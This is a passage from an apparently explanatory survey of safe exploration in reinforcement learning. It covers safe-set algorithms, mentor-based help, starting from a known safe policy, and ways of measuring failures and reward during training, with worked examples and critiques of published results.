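One kind of prior knowledge is that nearby states are about equally safe. A rover can then learn something about the next patch of ground from the patch it is on. The 2016 rover method that combined a safety constraint with the ability to return uses this assumption. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) uses similar safe sets in a faster algorithm called CoLSafe-MDP.

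Each state s has an unknown safety value g(s), and the state is safe if g(s) is at least a threshold h. The agent knows a few safe states to start from and where every action leads. It also knows a number L such that safety never changes by more than L per unit of distance. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It takes a noisy measurement of safety wherever it goes and averages nearby measurements. This gives a lower bound l(s) and an upper bound u(s) on the safety of each state.
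2. It certifies a state s if some state s′ in its current safe set satisfies l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h.
3. It keeps only the certified states that it can enter from the current safe set in one move and from which it can return through other certified states.
4. It repeats the calculation with the upper bounds to find states that could still turn out to be safe.
5. It travels, without leaving the safe set, to a state that borders one of these possibly safe states. If there are several, it picks the one whose bounds are furthest apart. It measures there and updates its sets.
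6. When the bounds are close enough together throughout the safe set, it stops exploring and maximises reward inside the set.

In the Mars experiment, the safety value is minus the tangent of the slope, and the limit is a slope of 29°, so the safety threshold h is about −0.554. Suppose that safety changes by at most 0.08 per cell and that one cell's lower bound is −0.40, a slope of about 22°. The next cell is then no worse than −0.48, so the agent certifies it. A cell two steps away could be as bad as −0.56, just below h, so the agent has to measure again before going there. If the assumptions hold, every state the agent visits is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ.

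Murali and colleagues ran the algorithm in simulation on a 40 × 40 grid of real Martian terrain, where about one-sixth of the cells were too steep. They compared it with SNO-MDP, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that require computation that grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Safe states certified | 1,979 | 674 |
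| Violations while exploring | 0 | 1 |
| Violations afterwards | 0 | 0 |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Computing time, exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time, afterwards | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |

The first row cannot be right as it stands, because a 40 × 40 grid has 1,600 cells, of which only about 1,330 are safe. Murali and colleagues do not explain how the algorithm certified 1,979. They also do not give the number of runs, so the single violation is weak evidence that SNO-MDP is less safe. The version of SNO-MDP they used stops expanding its safe set once the best policy appears to lie inside it, which may explain part of the gap in certified states. The difference in speed is more convincing, because CoLSafe-MDP does a constant amount of work for each new measurement. On a synthetic 20 × 20 grid, neither method broke the constraint and both earned similar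 rewards, though CoLSafe-MDP needed more steps.

The similarity assumption suits smooth hills but works badly where danger begins suddenly. If safe squares on the cliff grid have a value of 1 and cliff squares have a value of 0, safety can change by 1 between neighbouring squares, so L must be at least 1. Knowing that a square is safe then guarantees only that its neighbour's value is at least 0. With a safety threshold of 0.5, this is not enough to certify the neighbour, so the agent never leaves its starting set. If the designer sets L too low, the agent may certify a cliff square.

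### Asking a mentor

When the agent cannot infer enough from its surroundings, it can ask someone who knows them. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent sees an input at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step. The agent's score is its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, which is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes the probabilities, because in reality one can see only whether a catastrophe happened. Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run minus the agent's.

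The model also assumes that advice carries over between similar inputs. Copying what the mentor did for an input at distance D from the current one changes the agent's chance of surviving the step by at most L × D.

Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks its mentor for help less and less often as the run gets longer, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is safe. Their construction divides the inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one gives no information about any other section.

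For example, in a run of a million steps with 1,000 questions, about 31,600 sections, L = 1 and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, a wrong action adds only about a 1 in 126,000 chance of catastrophe on average. But the agent can ask about at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the others, so it acts wrongly on about 484,000 steps. Its chance of surviving the run is about 2%, while the mentor is certain to survive.

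The agent can do much better if it knows a limited class of policies that includes the mentor's. The class must be learnable, which roughly means that its policies cannot fit every possible pattern of right answers, as they could in the construction above. The agent gives each policy a weight. At occasional random steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have answered differently. On other steps, it picks a policy according to the weights. It takes the action that policy recommends if the mentor has taken the same action for a sufficiently similar input, and otherwise asks the mentor. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one is.

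Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the rate of questions then approach zero, but possibly very slowly. If n numbers describe each input, the upper bound on regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) over T steps, and the upper bound on the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds for a million steps with n = 1 are a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With n = 10, they are 0.52 and about 720,000, so the agent might ask on 72% of its steps and still be far less safe than the mentor. An agent may do better in practice, but these bounds guarantee little for inputs as complex as a camera image.

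That model only concerns survival. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to agents that must also earn reward in an environment with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets. They prove that the agent's regret and the number of questions it asks both grow sublinearly. The two-worlds example showed that an agent without help cannot achieve sublinear regret.

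Cohen and colleagues had earlier proposed an agent called Mentee, which leaves its exploration to a mentor. The more information it expects to gain from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. They proved that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of handing over control falls to zero. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps. On average, it did better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

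Mentee may still misjudge a state and enter a trap when it acts on its own, so the proof does not guarantee that it is safe overall. Cohen and colleagues think it would work better to have a mentor veto dangerous actions, if the mentor could recognise all of them. They doubt that mentors always can, since people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because they would never think of trying them.

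In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) train agents to detect and avoid states they cannot leave unaided, and to request help if they enter one anyway. For example, a robot arm that has pushed an object off a table can ask a person to put it back. This reduces supervision, but help that comes after the failure only works if people can repair the damage.

### Starting from a policy with room to spare

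An agent can also begin with a complete policy that is already safe. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a policy to prove zero constraint violation throughout learning for agents that pursue several conflicting goals. The policy's expected cost must be known and strictly below the budget. The paper's example is a cautious rule-based driving controller with strict speed limits.

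The gap between the known policy's cost and the budget pays for exploration. Before each episode, the agent works out a promising new policy and a pessimistic estimate U of its expected cost. If U exceeds the budget d, the agent runs the known policy, whose cost is γ, with probability

ψ = (U − d) / (U − γ)

and the new policy otherwise. Suppose the budget is 25, the known policy costs 5, and the new policy might cost 105. Then ψ = 80/100, so the agent runs the new policy in one episode out of five. The expected cost is at most 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 105 = 25, exactly the budget. If the known policy costs 20 instead, ψ rises to 80/85, and the agent can try the new policy in only about 6% of episodes.

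"Zero violation" therefore means only that the expected cost, averaged over the random choice between the two policies, stays within the budget. The erratic policy satisfied the same kind of limit. The model also starts a new episode after each attempt, so it leaves out failures the agent can never recover from.

Li and colleagues also consider agents that know less. An agent that knows the safe policy but not its cost can run that policy repeatedly to estimate the cost without violating the constraint. An agent that knows neither may violate the constraint, but they prove that the total violation stays below a constant however long the agent learns.

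Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also start from a safe policy but change it gradually. They aim to train language models and similar agents on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and they require every policy used in training to meet the harmlessness limits on average. The starting policy must meet each limit with a known margin. The method adds the logarithm of each margin, multiplied by a small weight, to the objective. The logarithm falls without bound as a margin approaches zero, which pushes the policy away from the boundary. The method also caps the size of each update so that no margin shrinks by more than half, so a margin of 0.4 can fall to 0.2 and then to 0.1 but cannot reach zero. Because the margins come from noisy judgements, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

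### The price in unexplored states and lost reward

The agent cannot use any of these kinds of knowledge to try the unknown action from the opening example and keep whatever it finds. An agent that relies on similarity tries the action only if it resembles something the agent has already certified. If the agent avoids the action and it was harmless, the agent gives up a value of 100.

A rover likewise never reaches a safe plateau surrounded by steep ground, because no certified path leads there. It may also fail to certify safe ground close to the limit. CoLSafe-MDP averages measurements from neighbouring cells, so its bounds always allow for some difference between a cell and its neighbours. Suppose again that safety changes by at most 0.08 per cell and that the agent averages over a radius of one cell. On terrain with a constant slope, a cell's lower bound then stays about 0.08 below its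 true value, and extending the certified set to the next cell subtracts another 0.08. The agent can therefore expand over slopes of up to about 21.5°. Slopes between 21.5° and 29° are also safe, but the agent cannot expand over them even with unlimited measurements.

The agent tries the unknown action only if its mentor does. If the mentor always takes the action with reward 1, neither of them discovers the one with reward 2. The agent may combine what it learns better than the mentor does, as Mentee did, but the proofs guarantee only that it will match the mentor. The agent also takes up the mentor's time and is exposed to any disaster the mentor's own policy would cause. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no one can supply a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application.

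A known safe policy lets the agent try the unknown action, but only rarely. If the budget allows a 5% chance of death per episode and the agent must assume that the action is fatal, the agent can try the action in only one episode out of 20. If the action is harmless, the agent needs 20 episodes on average to find out. A smaller gap between the known policy's cost and the budget slows learning further. Li and colleagues prove a bound on how far the final policy falls short of the best safe one. One term in the bound is inversely proportional to the square of this gap and to the square root of the number of episodes. Reducing the gap from 20 to 5 makes that term 16 times larger, so the agent needs 256 times as many episodes to compensate.

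Chen and colleagues measured the lost reward by comparing their method with one that satisfies the limits only on average over training. On a small artificial task with three constraints, the other method came closer to the best possible reward, but about two-thirds of its successive policies broke a limit, while none of theirs did. They then used both methods to adjust eight parameters of a 3-billion-parameter language model, with other models simulating the human judges. Over three runs, their method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74 without any policy exceeding the estimated limit. The other method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies exceeded the limit. Those that stayed within it still averaged 2.86, so more helpful safe policies existed, but Chen and colleagues' method had not reached them after 300 updates.

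## Measuring failures and reward during learning

Most studies of safe exploration, including the comparison by Chen and colleagues, report at least one figure for reward and one for harm. They calculate these figures differently, and the choice of method can change which agent looks safer.

### Two invented training runs

Suppose two robots learn to drive across a room that contains a danger zone. Each trains for five episodes of 100 steps. Every step inside the zone counts as unsafe, and the limit is 10 unsafe steps per episode. Robot A enters the zone once, in its first episode, and stays for 30 steps. Robot B enters the edge of the zone eight times in every episode, for one step each time.

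| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A: return | 10 | 30 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Robot A: unsafe steps | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot B: return | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| Robot B: unsafe steps | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If each entry into the zone counts as one failure, each robot does better on four of the eight common measures:

| Measure | Robot A | Robot B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
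| Total failures | 1 | 40 | A |
| Failures per episode | 0.2 | 8 | A |
| Cost rate | 0.06 | 0.08 | A |
| Longest unsafe stretch (EMCC) | 0.06 | 0.01 | B |
| Cumulative violation | 0.4 | 0 | B |
| Reward efficiency | 0.71 | 0.86 | B |
| Final return | 60 | 70 | B |
| Best return so far | 90 | 70 | A |

### Counting failures

The simplest measure is the total number of failures. If F_k is the number in episode k, the total over K episodes is

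F = F₁ + F₂ + … + F_K

Counting failures works well when each does about the same damage, such as falls that each require a repair. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) reports the count as a running total, which also shows when the failures happened. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the total and the time step by which 90% of the violations had occurred. An early time step suggests that the agent learned from its mistakes, but it could be the same for 10 violations as for 10,000.

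The total number of failures, F, is only comparable between agents with the same amount of experience. Dividing F by the number of episodes, K, allows for runs of different lengths, but this works badly when a failure ends the episode. Suppose two walking robots each train for 10,000 steps, and one falls every 10 steps while the other falls every 500. Both have one fall per episode, but the first falls 1,000 times and the second 20 times.

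Another option is to compare agents at the same level of skill. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, argue that the number of falls needed to reach a good reward limits training on real robots, so they count falls until the reward reaches a fixed threshold. In the invented example, both robots reach a threshold of 60 in their third episode. By the end of that episode, robot A has failed once and robot B 24 times. An agent that never reaches the threshold has no score on this measure, however few times it falls. None of the five methods that Daneshmand and colleagues compared with their own on a four-legged robot reached the threshold.

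*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) instead measures successes with a safe goal count, which is the number of training episodes in which the agent reaches the goal without violating any constraint. If both invented robots cross the room every time, robot A scores 4 and robot B scores 0. The count stays comparable when a change in the environment makes the safe route longer and so alters the reward. However, it treats an episode with one unsafe step the same as an episode with a hundred.

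### Cost rate and overshoot

Ray and colleagues measure harm during training by the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the total number of steps:

ρ = (C₁ + … + C_K) / (T₁ + … + T_K)

Here C_k is the cost of episode k and T_k is its length. A lower cost rate means fewer unsafe steps for the same amount of experience. If episodes last T steps, the average training episode is within the budget d when ρ × T ≤ d. For their budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the cost rate must be at most 0.025.

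Ray and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses of the cost rate. Early harm can be obscured in a long run because the rate is averaged over all steps. If an agent takes 50,000 unsafe steps in its first million steps and none afterwards, its cost rate falls from 0.05 after one million steps to 0.005 after ten million, although the harm is the same. The cost rate also doesn't show whether behaviour was steady or varied widely. Robot A's rate of 0.06 means an average of 6 unsafe steps per episode, which is within the budget of 10, but its first episode had 30.

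Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, measure this kind of overshoot directly. Their cumulative violation is

CumViol = (average over training of max(C(t) − d, 0)) / d

where C(t) is the evaluated cost per episode of the agent's policy after t steps. A value of 0.5 means that the average overshoot was half the budget. Robot A exceeded the budget by 20 in one episode out of five, an average of 4, so its cumulative violation is 4/10 = 0.4. Robot B never exceeded the budget and scores 0. Tomilin and colleagues found that on one task, a humanoid that must keep below a speed limit, three of the four methods they examined exceeded the budget during training, although all four ended within it. A table of final results would not show this.

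Ray and colleagues argue against measures that count only the excess over the budget, because equal total costs usually mean equal risk. Robot B takes more unsafe steps than robot A, yet robot B gets a perfect score on cumulative violation. Which measure is better depends on what the budget represents. If 10 unsafe steps in an episode do no harm, it makes sense to count only the excess. If the designer chose 10 because no agent could manage fewer, every unsafe step still matters.

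Cumulative violation also depends on how researchers measure C(t). Averaging over several episodes can hide violations, as with the erratic policy described earlier, whose average cost equalled its budget. Measuring C(t) in evaluation episodes without random actions can hide more, such as Q-learning's falls on the cliff grid.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) avoids both problems by checking the cost of each training episode. It reports two figures:

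- Violation rate: the number of training episodes over budget divided by the number of all training episodes.
- Violation magnitude: the average excess in the episodes that were over budget.

Their product is the average excess per episode. For robot A, this is 20% × 20 = 4, the same figure as before. Reporting the two factors separately shows whether an agent exceeds its budget often by a little or rarely by a lot.

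Other studies use similar names for different quantities. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) also reports a violation rate, but defines it as the percentage of separate test episodes that contain at least one violation. If the two robots kept behaving as they did in their last episodes, robot A would score 0% and robot B 100%, the reverse of their order on the other violation rate.

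*CSPO* (2026) defines violation frequency as the share of training epochs (rounds of collecting data and updating the policy) whose average cost is over the limit, counting only epochs after the first 30% of training. If each invented episode is an epoch, both robots score 0, because robot A's only violation came in the first fifth of training. This window is reasonable for checking whether an algorithm settles down, but it excludes the period when an agent has learned the least. *CSPO* also measures how many epochs an agent takes to return within the limit after exceeding it, which helps to identify wild swings that the cost rate doesn't show.

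### Unbroken stretches of unsafe steps

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that all these costs treat many brief violations like one long one. They illustrate this with two paths of similar total cost. One spends 8 steps in a row in a forbidden area, while the other never spends more than 3 in a row there. They consider the long stay more harmful. They also think it is less useful for learning, because brief contact with the edge of the area gives the agent more information about its location.

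Their measure is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). Agents collect episodes in batches between updates, and the calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a part of training, usually the first, middle or last third.
2. For each episode in that part, divide the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps by the length of the episode.
3. Take the highest of these values in each batch.
4. To concentrate on the worst behaviour, keep only the batches with the highest values, such as the top 10%.
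5. Average the remaining values.

If each episode is its own batch and the worst are not selected, robot A's values are 0.30, 0, 0, 0 and 0, giving an EMCC of 0.06. Robot B's EMCC is 0.01. Dividing training into thirds prevents later good behaviour from hiding a bad start.

Eckel and colleagues tested five algorithms on Circle2D, where an agent tries to approach the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden zone. In the hardest version, CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11. CPO's EMCC fell from 0.47 in the first third of training to 0.31 and then 0.20. WCSAC's values were 0.56, 0.57 and 0.50, so even late in training it had episodes in which the agent stayed in the zone for about half the time. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. However, CPO's final policy had an average cost of 8.28, above the limit of 5, while WCSAC's had a cost of 0.01. The comparison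 also used only three training runs per algorithm.

The two algorithms also used different batch sizes. CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC one, and the worst of ten episodes is usually worse than a single episode. Suppose that one episode in ten is unsafe for half its length without a break and the rest are safe. The basic EMCC is then about 0.33 with ten episodes per batch and 0.05 with one. Larger batches tend to worsen CPO's score, so they cannot explain why it scored better, but this sensitivity to batch size makes EMCC unreliable for comparing algorithms that collect data in batches of different sizes.

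EMCC also gives a low score to an agent that takes a short unsafe route every time. On the same task, the algorithm TRPO-Lagrangian learned to go straight through the forbidden zone. It had the lowest EMCC of the five algorithms in every third of training, and the highest cost rate. Its final policy spent an average of 9 steps per episode in the zone, nearly twice the limit. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the curve of cost per episode, which would reveal such a policy.

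Dividing by episode length, as EMCC does, accounts for episodes that end early, but it can understate long periods of unsafe behavior. On a one-legged hopping robot whose episodes end early if it falls, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB early in training, but its episodes were also much shorter. EMCC reversed the order, with 0.85 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.76 for SAC-LB. However, an agent that is unsafe for 8 steps in a row and falls after 10 scores 0.8, while one that is unsafe for 400 steps in a row out of 1,000 scores only 0.4. The second agent is far worse if damage grows with time spent in unsafe states.

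### Return at the end, along the way and at its best

Final return is the average return of the agent's policy at the end of training. Tomilin and colleagues compute it over 128 evaluation episodes. It is the best guide to how the agent will perform after training, but two agents with the same final return may have learned at very different speeds.

To measure speed, Tomilin and colleagues use reward efficiency:

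RewEff = (average return over training) / (best final return of any constrained method on the task)

Robot A's average return is 50 and robot B's is 60. The better of their final returns is 70, so their efficiencies are 50/70 = 0.71 and 60/70 = 0.86. These scores depend on which robots are compared. Adding a third robot with a final return of 100 would lower them to 0.5 and 0.6, even though robots A and B had not changed. Reward efficiency can also favour an agent that learns quickly because it takes risks. In the CRAX tests, the method with the highest average efficiency had the highest cumulative violation on seven of the eight tasks.

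Zhang and colleagues instead report the best return so far, averaged over several training runs. After k episodes it is

B_k = max(R₁, …, R_k)

where R_k is the return of episode k. It shows whether the agent has found a good way to do the task, even if its performance varies. But it can never fall. Robot A keeps its score of 90 although its return was only 60 in the last two episodes. An agent can even improve its score without learning anything. If its returns are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 100, its expected best is 50 after one episode and about 91 after ten.

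### Ranking agents by reward and safety together

Ray and colleagues use two rules to compare agents on both reward and safety. First, any agent whose final policy is over budget ranks below any agent whose final policy is within it. Second, if two agents are within budget and have trained for the same number of steps, one dominates if it is better on final return or cost rate and no worse on the other measure.

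Both invented robots end within the budget of 10, robot A with 0 unsafe steps and robot B with 8. Robot B has the higher final return and robot A the lower cost rate, so neither dominates. If the budget were 5, robot B would exceed it and rank below robot A, even if its return were a thousand times higher. It would also rank below a robot that never moved.

The strict cut-off matches the idea of a safety requirement, but it means that a small difference in measured cost can decide whether a policy passes. A policy with a true average cost of 24 can easily have a measured average of 26 in a test. Ray and colleagues therefore accept violations that are zero to within noise when they compare averages over many tasks.

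Dominance often leaves agents unranked. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of industrial planning problems, accepts this and warns that a single combined score can obscure the trade-off between reward and violation. It first identifies the algorithms that no other algorithm beats on both reward and violation. This set can include very cautious agents, because the agent with the fewest violations always belongs to it, even if that agent does nothing useful.

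Averaging over tasks creates another problem, because a return of 20 may be excellent on one task and poor on another. Ray and colleagues therefore divide each result by that of PPO, a standard algorithm that in this form ignores costs. For an agent with final return J, final cost C and cost rate ρ, the normalised figures are

return = J / J_PPO

violation = max(0, C − d) / max(0.000001, C_PPO − d)

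cost rate = ρ / ρ_PPO

Suppose the cost budget is 25, and PPO has a return of 20, a cost of 125 and a cost rate of 0.125. An agent with a return of 10, a cost of 35 and a cost rate of 0.05 then scores 10/20 = 0.5 for return, (35 − 25)/(125 − 25) = 0.1 for violation and 0.05/0.125 = 0.4 for cost rate.

The violation score can't be negative, so staying well within budget on one task doesn't cancel a violation on another. But a bad result on one task can still be hard to see in the average. An agent that scores 0.36 on one task and 0 on 17 others averages 0.02, which looks like almost perfect compliance.

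The formula also fails if PPO stays within the budget by itself. The denominator is then one millionth, so exceeding the budget by a single unsafe step gives a score of a million. Ray and colleagues' averages show no task where PPO stayed within the budget, but it ended within the budget on two of the eight easiest CRAX tasks. On such tasks the budget has little effect, so success is weak evidence that an algorithm can satisfy a constraint.

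### What a budget permits

Ray and colleagues trained their simpler robots for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. A budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode therefore permits

10,000 × 25 = 250,000 unsafe steps

in a training run that meets the budget on average. They trained their four-legged robot for ten times as long, so it could take 2.5 million. If a physical robot took ten steps per second, 250,000 unsafe steps would amount to almost seven hours of unsafe behaviour.

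The cost rate does not depend on when unsafe steps occur. An agent that was unsafe at every step of its first 250 episodes and safe throughout the other 9,750 would still have a cost rate of 0.025.

The budget for catastrophes needs to be far smaller. A budget of 0.0001 catastrophes per episode allows an average of one in 10,000 episodes. Few tests are long enough to show that an agent meets such a limit.

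### When a test finds no failures

If a policy fails in each episode with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean test is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if no failures occur in n episodes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 100 episodes without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure. If one failure occurs during the test, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the same claim needs about 47,000 episodes.

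Small tests are especially likely to miss rare but severe failures. The erratic policy, for example, was unsafe in only one episode out of 40. A test of ten episodes has a 78% chance of missing this behaviour, and a test of 128 episodes still has a 4% chance.

The rule applies to a fixed policy. The policy keeps changing during training, so a hundred episodes without a failure are weak evidence of how the agent will behave after its next update.

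It also matters whether the claim is about one policy or about the algorithm that produced it. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains each method ten times and tests one policy from each run on 1,000 episodes. If all 10,000 episodes were free of failures, one could say with 95% confidence that the average failure rate of those ten policies is below about 0.03%, and that the failure rate of any particular one is below about 0.3%. But with only ten training runs, one could say with the same confidence only that the algorithm produces a faulty policy in less than about 26% of runs. Improving this last figure would require more training runs, not more test episodes.

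### How many training runs

Two training runs of the same algorithm can end very differently, because chance affects both the agent's initial settings and its exploration. Researchers therefore repeat each run with different seeds, the numbers that start the random number generator. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and Castro (2021) criticised the common practice of comparing averages from a handful of runs without stating how uncertain those averages are, and asked researchers to report interval estimates.

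To measure how much the number of seeds matters, Tomilin and colleagues trained each of their eight algorithms with 20 seeds on eight tasks and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the final reward and cost. On average, the intervals were about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Adding more than five seeds helped less. With ten, the intervals were around ±5% on the easiest tasks and ±30% on the hardest, where some runs failed to learn a useful policy.

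The interval narrows so quickly at first because two or three runs give a poor estimate of how much runs vary, and the standard interval, based on Student's t-distribution, is made wider to account for this. It extends about 9 standard deviations either side of the mean with two runs, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten.

A narrow interval from three runs can still be misleading. On two of the CRAX tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. Ray et al. and Eckel et al. both used three seeds, so small differences between the algorithms in their tables may be due to chance.

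Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. It makes estimates of reward more stable but is a poor measure of safety on its own. If seven training runs have no unsafe steps and the eighth has 1,000, the interquartile mean is zero. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* reports interquartile means alongside the share of safe episodes and the largest violation in any episode. Those two additional measures would reveal the bad run.

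### Failures outside the count

Every measure above depends on when counting starts. Zhang and colleagues let their agents practise in several source environments before the test. A catastrophe during this practice neither ends the episode nor counts towards the reported total. This is fair if the practice takes place in a simulator, but on physical machines the total leaves out part of the damage.

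An agent may also rely on data or equipment that someone else obtained through failures. Daneshmand and colleagues point out that learning from a fixed dataset causes no new falls, but that collecting the dataset caused some. Their method needs a recovery controller, which takes over when the robot leaves a safe region. They report that the method leads to fewer falls, provided that such a controller is already available. If someone trained the controller by trial and error on a real robot, the comparison should also include the falls from that training.

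Rescues can have drawbacks even when they prevent a failure, since a person may have to stop a robot arm or a controller may put extra strain on the motors. *SEVI* (2026), which covers learning in the real world, counts recovery interventions as well as unsafe events throughout the online training session. Without the count of interventions, an agent that needed rescuing a thousand times could look as safe as one that never got into danger.

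Tuning can add far more uncounted failures, because researchers usually train an algorithm many times to choose its hyperparameters, which are settings such as how far the policy may change in one update. These settings can determine which algorithm performs best in a comparison. On a CRAX task where a robot pushes a block, Tomilin and colleagues lowered one such setting from 0.3 to 0.1. The rewards of three algorithms rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of an algorithm that had beaten them before.

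Suppose a team tries 20 combinations of settings with three seeds each, and every run takes the 250,000 unsafe steps that Ray and colleagues' budget permits. The search then involves 15 million unsafe steps, but a report on one final run includes only 250,000 of them. If the team tuned its algorithm on a physical robot, the robot would take all 15 million.

Selecting the best policy afterwards has a similar effect. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* tested policies periodically during training and chose one from each run, ten in all. The 1,000 new episodes give a fair estimate of how safe each chosen policy is, but they do not include failures by the rejected policies or failures during training.

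## Adapting to a longer pole, a wider car and a disabled joint

An agent can fail in a simulator without doing damage, but the machine it later controls will never match the simulated one exactly. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues built a test around this mismatch and called the problem safety-critical adaptation. The agent first trains in varied source environments where failures are harmless, then has a few episodes to adapt to a target environment with a different body or different physics, where failures count. They compare the agent to an experienced driver in an unfamiliar rental car, who drives slowly and takes wide turns until she knows how the car responds.

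A catastrophe in the target environment ends the episode immediately. The agent has no direct information about what has changed, so it must infer this from the effects of its actions.

### The four tasks

All four tasks are simulated. Each varies one property of the body or of the objects it handles.

| Task | Source environments | Target environments | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart (cartpole) | Pole length from 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | The pole falls below the cart, or the cart leaves its rail |
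| Turning right at a corner in the Duckietown driving simulator | Car width from 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.075, 0.1, 0.125, 0.15, 0.175, 0.2 | The car touches the edge of the road |
| Running with the half-cheetah, a two-legged robot | One joint disabled, chosen at random | Front foot disabled, which never happens in training | The head touches the floor |
| Rotating two balls in a robot hand | Ball size from 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.0255, 0.0265, 0.0275, 0.028, 0.0285, 0.029 | The hand drops a ball |

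The pole of 0.6, the car of 0.075 and the ball of 0.0265 lie within the training range, so they test each method when little has changed. The longest pole is more than three times as long as any in training and the widest car is twice as wide, but the largest ball is only about 7% larger.

The width of the car also changes which positions are catastrophic. A car driving parallel to the edge of the road touches the edge when its centre is half the car's width away, which is 0.05 for the widest car in training and 0.1 for the widest target car. With its centre 0.08 from the edge, the widest target car is over the edge, while every training car would have been safe. The agent observes its position, speed and steering angle, but not its width. It also loses points at every step in proportion to its distance from the goal, which gives it a reason to cut the corner.

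### How CARL plans

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Cautious Adaptation in RL (CARL), learns to predict what its actions will do and plans with those predictions. It extends PETS, a planning method from 2018, and works as follows:

1. At the start of each training episode, it picks a source environment at random. It records the result of every action and whether the new state was a catastrophe.
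2. It trains an ensemble of five neural networks on these records. Each network predicts a range of possible next states and the probability of a catastrophe. The networks never receive the pole length or car width, so their predictions have to allow for all the values they have met.
3. In the target environment, it generates several hundred candidate sequences of actions. These are 25 steps long for the pole and the car, and 10 for the half-cheetah.
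4. It uses the networks to simulate many possible outcomes of each sequence, and gives the sequence a cautious score.
5. It refines the best candidates, selects the sequence with the highest score and takes only its first action. Then it plans again from the new state.
6. It adds what happened to its records and continues to train the networks on old and new data together. Their predictions narrow as it gains experience with the target.

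During source training, the agent scores a sequence by its average predicted reward, and it becomes cautious only in the target environment. PETS could not solve the hand task, so Zhang and colleagues added the same caution to another planning method, PDDM, for that task.

### Two cautious scores

One version, CARL (Reward), ignores the better outcomes. If the networks simulate N outcomes with rewards r₁ to r_N, the score of an action sequence A is

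R_γ(A) = (sum of the rewards at or below the (100 − γ)th percentile) / N

where γ sets the degree of caution. Zhang and colleagues used γ = 50, which counts only the worse half.

Suppose one sequence has simulated rewards of 12, 10, 8 and −20, and another has 3, 2.5, 1.5 and 1. The first has the higher mean, 2.5 against 2, so an ordinary planner chooses it. With γ = 50, the first scores (8 − 20)/4 = −3 and the second scores (1.5 + 1)/4 = 0.625, so the cautious planner chooses the second. This applies the idea of conditional value at risk to predicted rewards. The method needs no information about catastrophes, but it can avoid only those that lower the reward.

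The other version, CARL (State), subtracts a penalty for predicted catastrophes:

R_λ(A) = R(A) − λ × g(A)

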